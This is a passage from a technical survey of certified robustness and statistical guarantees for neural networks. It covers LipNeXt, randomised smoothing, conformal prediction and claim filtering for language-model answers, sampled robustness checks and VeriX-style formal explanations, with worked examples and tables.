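In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the approach to 2 billion parameters. Their optimiser updates the orthogonal matrix directly. It removes the part of each gradient step that would break orthogonality, then multiplies the matrix by a small rotation. Computing that rotation exactly is slow, so the optimiser uses the first few terms of a series, which give a close approximation because training steps are small. The errors build up, so after each pass through the training data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

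LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a filter on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, reverses its sign, so LipNeXt uses plain shifts instead. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, moves a quarter of them by one position (up, down, left or right), and mixes them again. Over many blocks, the shifts spread information across the image. Without them, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 85.0% to 62.2%.

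The table shows results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz-based designs. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the two radii.

| Network | Parameters | ε | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet with extra generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
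| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The gain at ε = 1 is large, but at 36/255 LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point above that of the best BRONet, which has less than a twentieth of the parameters. BRONet did need extra training images to reach that accuracy. Doubling LipNeXt from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters raised its certified accuracy by 0.9 points at the smaller radius and 1.3 at the larger. At this rate, scaling would take a very long time to close the gap with uncertified networks.

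LipNeXt is about 19 points less accurate than ResNet-50 at the smaller radius and 35 points less accurate at the larger. ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier from 2015 with about 25 million parameters, gets roughly 76% of ImageNet images right, and the best uncertified models get about 90%. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) also notes that designs of this kind often lose accuracy on high-resolution images. This is probably because a network whose scores change slowly cannot react strongly to fine detail, and some ImageNet classes, such as similar breeds of dog, differ mainly in detail.

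### What the radii mean in pixels

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Researchers usually scale these values to between 0 and 1 and measure Euclidean distance over all of them, as *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) does. If k values each change by one brightness step (1/255), the image moves a distance of √k/255.

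A radius of 36/255 therefore covers one-step changes to any 1,296 values, less than 1% of the image, or a 36-step change to a single value. A radius of 1 covers one-step changes to any 65,025 values, about 43% of the image, or a change to one value from its minimum to its maximum.

Brightening the whole photograph by a single step, which nobody would notice, moves it a distance of about 1.52, outside both radii. These certificates protect against some of the faint, carefully chosen changes that attackers use, but they don't cover even a slight difference in exposure.

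### Why attention has no simple Lipschitz bound

LipNeXt also leaves out attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input. Attention replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items, where the weights depend on products between items. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the standard version has no global Lipschitz bound.

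The simplest form of attention has no Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs. In the sequence 0, s, −s, with s positive, the weights for the first item depend on its product with each item. These products are all zero, so the three weights are equal and the weighted average is 0. If the first item increases slightly, the weights shift towards s and the average rises at a rate of (1 + 2s²)/3. That rate is 1 when s is 1, 67 when s is 10, and 6,667 when s is 100, and it grows without limit as s increases.

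Restricting the inputs to a fixed range gives a finite bound, but the bound depends on the range. Researchers have also modified attention to make it Lipschitz. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 145 million parameters this way. With a bound below 10, the largest model predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) of internet text with 21.2% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264.

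The 10^264 bound is probably very loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the model with that bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. But a certifier can use only a proven bound, and dividing any realistic margin by 10^264 gives a radius of practically zero. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

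## Certifying a decision by adding random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the difficulty with transformers because its proof doesn't depend on what is inside the network. The method runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. If one class wins by a large enough margin, no small change to the input can overturn the result. But each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and producing one can take 100,000 runs of the network.

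The standard version of this method comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which found the largest radius that can be proved from the votes alone. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for the same idea.

### From votes to a radius

The method starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. A program makes a noisy copy of an input by adding to each value a separate random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to assign to such a copy.

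Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates them:

1. It runs f on a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, and picks the most common class, A.
2. It runs f on a much larger batch, usually 100,000, and counts how often f chooses A.
3. It turns the count into a lower bound pA on the probability that f chooses A. The bound is too high with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
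4. If pA is above 1/2, it returns A and a certified radius. Otherwise it abstains.

The second batch has to be new because class A may have had the highest count in the first batch partly by luck, and that count would then be too high.

If pB is an upper bound on the probability of every other class, the certified radius in Euclidean distance is:

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p of the distribution below it. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The program usually skips estimating pB and uses 1 − pA, since the other classes cannot have more than that between them. Φ⁻¹(1 − pA) equals −Φ⁻¹(pA), so the formula becomes:

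R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA)

This shortcut loses some certificates when the votes are spread over many classes. With σ = 0.5, if A had a probability of 45% and no other class had more than 10%, the full formula would give a radius of 0.29, but the shortcut would give no certificate.

The table shows the results of the short formula for σ = 0.5, 100,000 copies and α = 0.001.

| Copies classified as A | Lower bound pA | Certified radius |
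|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.906 |
| 99,000 | 98.90% | 1.145 |
| 90,000 | 89.70% | 0.632 |
| 60,000 | 59.52% | 0.120 |
| 50,000 | below 50% | abstains |

Losing 1% of the votes cuts the radius by 40%. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 1.906, because testing 100,000 copies cannot rule out a very small probability of another class. That radius still covers brightening a 224 × 224 photograph by one step, a distance of about 1.52.

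More copies help very slowly. If all of them agree, 1,000 copies give a radius of 1.23 and 10 million give about 2.4.

### Why no small change can overturn the vote

The proof considers the worst base classifier that fits the votes. If an attacker moves the input x by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, so points further in the direction of δ become more likely and points in the opposite direction less likely. The worst classifier would therefore assign the other class to the points furthest in the direction of δ.

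This worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. A share pA of the original cloud lies on the same side of the boundary as x, so the boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(pA) away from x. When the input reaches the boundary, half of the cloud is on each side and class A loses its majority. For any other base classifier with the same pA, class A keeps its majority for at least that distance.

The worst-case classifier is consistent with the votes, so no proof that uses only pA and the bound 1 − pA could certify a larger radius. A real network is usually less fragile than this classifier, so its smoothed version may be stable well beyond the certified radius.

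### What a certificate costs

For a model that takes 10 milliseconds per run, 100,100 runs in sequence take nearly 17 minutes. Using 1,000 copies in the second batch reduces the time to 11 seconds but limits the radius to 1.23 at σ = 0.5. The runs are independent, so a graphics processor can do many at once. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card.

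Getting the smoothed classifier's decision without a radius takes much less computation. With 100 copies of each ImageNet image, it took 0.15 seconds per image, and the program abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

### What the guarantee covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f, and the two can disagree. For example, the two-input network from earlier chooses class A whenever x2 and x1 + x2 are both positive, so it chooses A at (0.5, 0.02), with a margin of 0.04. With σ = 0.5, about 51% of the noisy copies of that point fall in class B, so the smoothed classifier chooses B. A live system that uses these certificates must therefore return the result of the vote. If it returned the output of a single run of the original network instead, the certificate could belong to a different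 decision.

Each certificate can also be wrong with probability up to α. At α = 0.001, a million certificates may include about a thousand false ones, with no indication of which ones. The actual number is probably much lower, because when the lower bound is slightly too high, the certificate is false only if the smoothed classifier is nearly as fragile as the worst case.

A smaller α reduces the radius only slightly. With α at one in a million, a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies gives a radius of 1.82, compared with 1.91 before, and the expected number of false certificates in a million decisions is at most one. This setting is better for a system that makes many decisions.

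These probabilities come from the random noise, so they hold only if an attacker cannot predict it. The guarantee also doesn't prevent an attacker from forcing abstentions. A change slightly smaller than the true radius leaves class A with a bare majority, and the program then often abstains because the vote is too close.

### Noise, accuracy and denoising

The radius is proportional to σ, so adding more noise can allow larger changes to be certified, but it also hides the content of the image. At σ = 0.5, the noise moves a 224 × 224 colour photograph by a distance of about 194, roughly a hundred times the largest radius in the table above. The smoothed classifier is accurate only if f can still recognise images this noisy.

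An ordinary network usually can't classify noisy images reliably, because it has never seen images like these. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply when the base classifier was trained only on clean images. The theorem holds for any base classifier, but in practice developers have to train it on noisy images.

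*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for this training by putting an existing diffusion model in front of an existing classifier and treating the pair as the base classifier. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to recover clean images from noisy ones. Each noisy copy goes through the diffusion model once and then to the classifier. Generating an image from scratch takes hundreds of passes, but a single pass was faster and more accurate here. Repeated passes add new noise and can destroy information about the original.

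The table compares their ImageNet results with those of Cohen and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images. Each row uses the best noise level for that radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy, 2019 | Ordinary accuracy, 2019 | Certified accuracy, 2022 | Ordinary accuracy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
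| 3 | 12% | 44% | 13.1% | 60.0% |

The 2022 classifier, BEiT, is a transformer with 305 million parameters, so smoothing can certify networks for which nobody has found a useful Lipschitz bound. At radius 1, even the 2019 result is well above the 22.4% that LipNeXt certifies, though LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and need only one run. The gain from 2019 to 2022 is not all due to denoising, because the newer models also trained on extra data. At radius 3, where an earlier smoothing method had already certified 23.4%, the advantage disappears.

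Denoising adds computation to each run. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image and passed every copy through two models with a combined 857 million parameters. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains one model to denoise and classify in a single prediction. This cut computation by a factor of 85 on average compared with diffusion-based methods and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by an average of 5.3%.

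### Limits for other distances

Smoothing with normally distributed noise suits Euclidean distance, and converting a certificate to ℓ∞ shrinks its radius. If each of d values changes by at most r, the input moves a Euclidean distance of at most r√d, so a Euclidean radius R becomes an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is 388, so the best radius in the earlier table, 1.906, becomes 0.0049, or about 1.25 brightness steps. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 values, the same radius becomes nearly 9 steps.

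Changing the noise distribution would not help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that the ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d for any method that draws the noise for each value independently from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. Their proof uses a base classifier that sums the input values and compares the total with a threshold. Raising every value by ε raises the total by dε, but the noise in the total has a standard deviation of σ√d. The change therefore outweighs the noise once ε is much larger than σ/√d.

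*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extended the result to every noise distribution. Certifying a fixed ℓ∞ radius for all base classifiers requires the noise on 99% of the pixels to grow in proportion to √d, which eventually obscures the image.

The problem may be less severe in practice for two reasons. First, Cohen and colleagues point out that larger versions of the same picture tolerate more noise. When a picture goes from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels, 16 pixels replace each original pixel, and averaging them cuts the noise to a quarter. Developers can therefore raise σ with the resolution, which offsets at least part of the loss. Second, the limits apply only to proofs that use just the class probabilities under noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reports that an algorithm that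 used more information about the base classifier improved the radius but was 100 times slower.

### Reducing the number of runs

Most recent work on smoothing tries to reduce the computation it requires. Lin and colleagues replace most of the network with a linear approximation around the input, so they can calculate an approximate distribution of the class scores under noise and sample from it instead of running the network on thousands of noisy copies. This cut the computation needed for certification nearly tenfold on ordinary hardware and made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

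The linear approximation is the weak point because it is accurate only for small noise. The statistical bound covers the error from drawing a limited number of samples, but not the difference between the approximation and the real network. Without a separate bound on that difference, these certificates are weaker than those from ordinary smoothing.

Other methods still run the network on noisy copies but stop early when more would make little difference. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, two methods of this kind averaged 5,883 and 7,281 runs per image instead of 10,000. RRISE itself needs only one. It does the sampling in advance and trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict how the vote would come out:

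1. Before deployment, a program runs the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and records the votes.
2. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier. Its last layer is trained to predict the recorded vote shares from the clean image.
3. On a separate set of calibration images, the program compares the surrogate's predictions with real votes. It then chooses an offset large enough that predictions minus the offset are rarely too high.
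4. For each live input, the surrogate runs once. The program subtracts the offset from the highest predicted share and uses the result as pA in the radius formula.

Preparing RRISE took 500 million to 1 billion runs, so it uses less total computation than full sampling only after about 50,000 to 100,000 decisions. Park and colleagues report that its certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of full sampling's on four sets of images. On CIFAR-10, for example, RRISE reached 70.26% and full sampling reached 70.88%.

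In these results, each certificate can have up to a 25% chance of being wrong, for both RRISE and sampling. Cohen and colleagues allowed 0.1%. At a stricter 1%, the offset on CIFAR-10 rises from 0.02 to 0.40. Since no predicted share can exceed 1, pA is then at most 0.60, and the radius at their noise level of 0.25 is at most 0.06. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the offset is 0.76, so pA is at most 0.24 and RRISE cannot certify anything.

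Yet the listed certified accuracy for CIFAR-100 is 33.91% at this level, the same as at 25%. It should be zero by Park and colleagues' definition. The published figures probably leave out the offset. If so, they do not show that RRISE certifies as many decisions as sampling does.

RRISE also assumes that inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Ordinary smoothing does not need this assumption, because its guarantee holds for any input. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a system may need recalibration when its inputs change. Attacks are a more serious problem, because an attacker could search for inputs where the surrogate's prediction is far too high. RRISE's guarantee does not cover those inputs, although attacks are the main reason for wanting a certificate.

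ProxC, a method from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, November 2026), handles this better. It first runs full smoothing on a few hundred calibration images to find the ones that full smoothing cannot certify. It then sets a threshold on the classifier's score so that a fast test rarely approves those images. The test adds noise to the live input once and approves the decision if the score is above the threshold. The noise limits how much a small change to the input can affect the chance of approval, and the threshold allows for that effect. Only the original input, before any attack, has to come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

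The table gives their ImageNet results at a radius of 0.14. In the last row, the system runs full smoothing whenever the low-compute test rejects an input.

| Method | Decisions certified | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.11% | 51 |
| ProxC, then full smoothing if rejected | 72.35% | 829 |

Of the 51 runs, 50 are for the vote that decides the class. ProxC needs far fewer runs, but it gives a different kind of guarantee. It limits the share of all inputs for which an attack flips the decision and the test still approves it. The limit was 5%, and the measured share was 2.29%. ProxC on its own approved 56% of inputs, so a 5% share would be about one in eleven of its approvals. The limit is an average, so Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the error rate can be higher for a rare class.

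## Statistical guarantees over many decisions

ProxC guarantees a limit on an average error rate. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives the same kind of guarantee. It returns a set of candidate answers and limits how often such sets leave out the true one. Robustness certificates don't show whether an answer is correct, since a stable decision can still be wrong. Conformal prediction also works with a model of any size, because it uses only the model's outputs.

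### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version needs a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples that played no part in training. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the steps:

1. Choose a score that measures how badly an answer fits an input. For a classifier, this can be 1 minus the probability that the model gives to a class.
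2. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration examples, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. For a target coverage of 1 − α, take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold q.
4. For a new input, output every answer whose score is at most q.

Suppose a vehicle classifier has 19 calibration images and the target is 90%. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest score. If the two largest scores are 0.70 and 0.90, then q is 0.70, and the system outputs every class with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives an image probabilities of 55% for lorry, 35% for bus and 10% for car, the set is {lorry, bus}. If it gives car a probability of 96%, the set is {car}.

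The coverage theorem guarantees that the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to come in any order. Independent draws from a single unchanging source meet this condition.

The proof uses only the order of the scores. If there are no ties, the score of the new image's true answer is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 20th among the 20 scores. The set contains the true answer if that score is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. The formula uses n + 1 to count the new image. With 10 calibration images, for example, the ninth smallest score covers 90% of them but covers a new image with a probability of only 9/11, or 82%.

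This proof does not depend on the model's accuracy. A poor model gives high scores to many true answers, which raises q and makes the sets larger.

### What 90% coverage means for one decision

The 90% figure describes the procedure, averaged over random draws of the calibration set and the new input, rather than any single set. For a photograph of a bus, the set {lorry, bus} contains the one right answer. If no class reaches a probability of 0.30, the set is empty and therefore certainly wrong. A set that contains every class is certainly right.

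An unlucky calibration set can lower coverage for every later decision. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the distribution of long-run coverage for a single calibration set of independent examples. With 19 examples and a 90% target, coverage has about an 8% chance of being below 80%. With 999 examples, coverage is usually within two percentage points of the target.

The theorem guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs, and more calibration data does not change that. Someone relying on one decision would prefer conditional coverage, meaning at least 90% coverage for inputs exactly like the one being decided. Suppose 80% of images are easy and 20% are hard because they were taken at night. If coverage is 98% on the easy images and 58% on the hard ones, the average is 90% and the theorem holds, but the sets for night images are wrong 42% of the time.

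*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure, with 95% marginal coverage. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for more than 95% of older patients.

Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage. If inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees it for every distribution must give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input. Vladimir Vovk proved this in 2012 and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, and Barber and colleagues restate it. For example, a new patient's exact age, weight and blood pressure almost never match those of a calibration patient. Unless we assume that similar patients respond similarly, the calibration data give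 no information about the new patient, and the only safe range includes every possible value.

A weaker goal is 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Aiming for 99.5% coverage overall achieves this, because errors then affect at most 0.5% of all patients, which is 5% of the smallest such group. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better than this crude one, so the ranges have to be very wide.

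### Guarantees for groups, losses and changing data

Guarantees are still possible for groups that developers choose in advance. Mondrian conformal prediction computes a separate threshold from each group's calibration examples, so night images get their own 90% guarantee, usually with larger sets. The system must identify which group a live input belongs to. Each group needs at least 9 calibration examples for a 90% target, and many more for a stable threshold. Hard cases that developers did not define as a group get no guarantee of their own. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends the approach to overlapping groups and to changes in the mix of inputs, provided a fixed list of features can describe those changes.

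Conformal risk control limits the expected size of an error, such as the share of a tumour that a model fails to mark on a scan, instead of the probability of an error. *IntroConformal* (2026) uses it to limit the expected share of unsupported claims in a model's descriptions of images. The usual proof assumes that the data are exchangeable and that the error never grows as the threshold becomes stricter. The share of unsupported claims can violate the second assumption, because removing a supported claim raises the share. This use therefore needs an extra adjustment. The limit still applies only to the average over inputs.

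Some methods relax the exchangeability assumption. If the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and answers stays the same, developers can restore coverage by giving more weight to calibration examples of kinds that have become more common. They have to know, or estimate well, how much more common each kind has become. When data points depend on one another, *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) gives conditions under which ordinary split conformal prediction loses only a little coverage.

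Online methods adjust the threshold after every decision, loosening it after an error and tightening it slightly after a success. This keeps the long-run error rate near the target even if an adversary chooses the inputs. But these methods need the true answer after each decision, and the errors can still fall mostly on one group.

### Removing claims from a language model's answer

A language model's answer is free text, so a system can't list every possible answer and score each one. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed removing doubtful claims until the rest are likely to be true. The method splits an answer into claims and gives each one a confidence score, for example by asking the model the same question five more times and counting how often the claim reappears.

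For each calibration question, the researchers marked which claims in the answer were true. A program found the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim from that answer. The corrected quantile of these thresholds becomes the threshold for new answers. With a 90% target, the claims left in a new answer are all true with at least 90% probability. In their tests on short biographies by GPT-4, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to 80%, and about half of the claims remained.

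An answer with no claims left counts as a success. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) measured how much this matters. The study took 60 questions each from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents; Natural Questions, which contains real search queries; and TriviaQA. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini answered them using passages retrieved in up to three rounds. A claim scored highly if a retrieved passage closely matched both the claim and the question. The model that wrote the answers also judged which claims the evidence supported. Rehman and Yeh averaged the results over 100 random splits into 30 calibration and 30 test questions.

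Without filtering, between 56% and 76% of answers contained only supported claims, depending on the model and the collection. Filtering with a 95% target raised the share to between 95.8% and 97.2%. The table shows how much text remained after filtering.

| Model and questions | Answers not empty | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 22.0% | 8.4% | 90.8% |
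| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 31.9% | 14.9% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 51.4% | 28.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the filter removed every claim from 90% of the answers, and 28% of the remaining answers still contained an unsupported claim. A user who sees only the non-empty answers gets much less than 95% reliability.

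A better set-up would probably lose less text. With 30 calibration questions, a 95% target sets the threshold at the highest of the 30 values, so one high-scoring false claim can raise it enough to remove nearly all the text. The scores are also crude, because a false claim on the right topic may match a passage as closely as a true one. Both models date from 2024.

Even with better scores, the guarantee would still require exchangeability. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on answers from smaller models. The share of fully factual answers sometimes fell below the target, especially on mathematics problems. It also fell when they replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share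 back up to the target but left more answers empty. Developers who switch to a new model should therefore recalibrate the filter.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) also shows the gap between marginal and conditional coverage. With one threshold for eight topics and a target of 80%, coverage for Gemma-3 12B was 87.7% on films but only 65.1% on artworks, so 35% of the filtered answers about artworks contained a false claim. A separate threshold for each topic raised coverage on artworks to 80.0%. Another method, which predicts a threshold from the question and needs no topic labels, reached 81.2%, though its formal guarantee is only marginal. This method and the single threshold each removed about 81% of the correct claims.

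Removing claims one at a time works poorly for reasoning, because later steps may depend on a removed step. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) instead filters steps using a graph of their dependencies. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that this assumes access to the true dependencies, which may not be available in practice.

### Checking robustness on a random sample

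Sampling can also extend local robustness checks to unchecked inputs. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri et al., 2025) draws a large random sample of inputs and records the network's confidence on each, along with the distance to the nearest counterexample according to a local check. If the sample contains no input with both a confidence of at least 0.9 and a counterexample within a distance of 0.01, such inputs are probably rare among unseen inputs.

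If at least one input in 10,000 were confident but fragile, a random sample of 53,000 would miss them all only 0.5% of the time. Blohm and colleagues want a guarantee that holds for every combination of confidence and distance at once, which raises the sample size to 989,534. The required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the network or the images, because the argument uses only the confidence and distance recorded for each input. If confident inputs make up at least 1% of all inputs, the result is that fewer than 1% of confident inputs are fragile. The chance that this conclusion is wrong because of an unlucky sample is at most 1%.

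They tested the method in 230 trials on 40 networks with up to 9.5 million parameters, and the limits held on separate test images in 211 of them. The image collections they used contain far fewer than a million images, so they created samples by adding noise to existing images instead of drawing truly random ones. Their theorem allows for only a tiny difference between the sampled inputs and real ones. If the probability of some event can differ by 0.1 percentage points between the two, the limit on fragile inputs rises from 1% to about 12%. At 0.5 points, it exceeds 100% and is meaningless. The 211 successes are therefore better seen as experimental evidence than as confirmation of the theorem.

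For the largest networks, the local check was an attack that searches for counterexamples and may miss the nearest one. Those results give an upper limit on how often this attack would succeed, and a stronger attack might succeed more often. In other trials, on networks with up to 1.7 million parameters, a bound propagation tool proved each sampled input robust up to some distance. That check is slower, so these trials used 31,635 images and a looser limit of 5%.

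For a live decision, the system can use the network's confidence to look up a distance without running a verifier. A small share of inputs will have a closer counterexample than the lookup suggests, and the lookup does not show which ones. As with RRISE, the guarantee does not cover inputs that an attacker has chosen, whereas a proof of local robustness for the live input holds regardless of where that input came from.

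## Proving which inputs a decision depended on

A proof of local robustness lets every input feature vary at once. If some features stay at their actual values while the rest vary, the same kind of proof can show that the fixed features were enough to determine the decision. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) calls such a set of fixed features a robust explanation. Every input that matches the actual one on those features, and differs from it by at most ε elsewhere, gets the same decision. The set of all features always meets this condition, so an explanation is informative only if it fixes as few features as possible.

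For the two-input network at (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.6, the explanation is x2 alone. With x2 fixed at 0.5, x1 can be anything from −0.1 to 1.1. If x1 is at least 0.5, the margin is (x1 + 0.5) − (x1 − 0.5) = 1. If x1 is smaller, h2 is zero and the margin is x1 + 0.5, which is at least 0.4. The decision is therefore A for every x1 in this range. Fixing only x1 is not enough, because (0.5, −0.1) is in class B.

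The explanation depends on ε. Below 0.5 it is empty, because no change within the range alters the decision. From 0.5 up to 1 it contains only x2, and from 1 upwards it contains both inputs. An empty explanation means only that the range was too small to reveal what the decision was based on. Wu and colleagues got an empty explanation for a handwritten 0 when pixel brightness could change by only 1%.

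### Heuristic explanations

Most explanation tools give no such guarantee. A saliency map, for example, colours each pixel by how strongly a tiny change in it affects the score. At (0.5, 0.5), standard software computes a slope of 1 for both x1 and x2 (it treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as 0), so a saliency map would show them as equally important. But these slopes describe only tiny changes, and over the wider range the decision depends on x2 alone.

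Anchors, another heuristic tool, picks out regions of an image that are almost sufficient for the decision. Wu and colleagues generated 100 such explanations for handwritten digits from MNIST and 100 for traffic signs from GTSRB, then superimposed each one on 1,000 other images. Only 37 of the digit explanations and 15 of the sign explanations kept the decision unchanged every time.

The paper lists VeriX's explanations as 100% robust, but that figure covers only brightness changes of up to 5% for digits and 0.5% for signs. Pasting in another image is a much larger change, and VeriX's explanations might fail that test too. They are also smaller, averaging 181 pixels for digits compared with 495 for Anchors, but this does not make them better, because a guarantee over a narrow range needs fewer fixed pixels.

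### Minimal and minimum explanations

"Smallest" can mean two things. An explanation is minimal if dropping any one feature would break the guarantee, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a high income, or who has both savings and a steady job, and an applicant has all three. Savings and job together form a minimal explanation, since neither is enough alone. Income alone is the minimum explanation, since it uses only one feature.

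A program can find a minimal explanation by trying to drop each feature once. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, that takes 784 calls to a verifier. Finding a minimum explanation requires ruling out every smaller set, and there are about 10^236 sets of pixels. Some algorithms avoid trying them all, but this is still much harder than finding a minimal one.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that, for ReLU networks with yes-or-no inputs, checking whether a given set of features is an explanation is coNP-complete, about as hard as ordinary verification. Deciding whether any explanation has at most k features is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so it would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step. Both tasks are easy for a linear classifier, because a program can compute each feature's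 worst effect on the score separately.

A weaker guarantee can make the search easier. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) considers setting every feature outside the set to one baseline value, such as black. Checking a set then takes a single run of the network, and finding the minimum set becomes NP-complete. But the guarantee covers only that one replacement. Requiring the decision to hold only with high probability helps less. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a minimal explanation of this kind for neural networks unless P = NP.

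### The VeriX procedure

VeriX looks for a minimal explanation:

1. It ranks the features by how much the network's confidence changes when it deletes or inverts each one, and starts with the least sensitive.
2. It frees the next feature, along with all those it has already freed, and holds the rest at their actual values.
3. It asks a verifier whether any input in this range gets a different decision.
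4. If the verifier proves that none does, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the feature goes back to its actual value and joins the explanation.

The table shows the two steps for the two-input network with ε = 0.6.

| Step | Range of x1 | Range of x2 | Verifier's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free x1 | −0.1 to 1.1 | 0.5 | Proved, margin at least 0.4 | x1 stays free |
| Free x2 as well | −0.1 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 1.1 | Counterexample (0.5, −0.1) | x2 joins the explanation |

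Earlier features must stay free during later checks because two features can be irrelevant separately but not together. In the lending example, the approval doesn't change if only income or only savings changes, but it does if both change.

If the verifier times out, VeriX keeps the feature, so the explanation is still sound but may not be minimal. Replacing the complete verifier with a single round of bound propagation has the same effect. For digits, this raised the average explanation from 181 to 331 pixels and cut the time from 175 to 106 seconds. The order in which VeriX checks features also affects the size of the explanation, and a random order gave 294 pixels.

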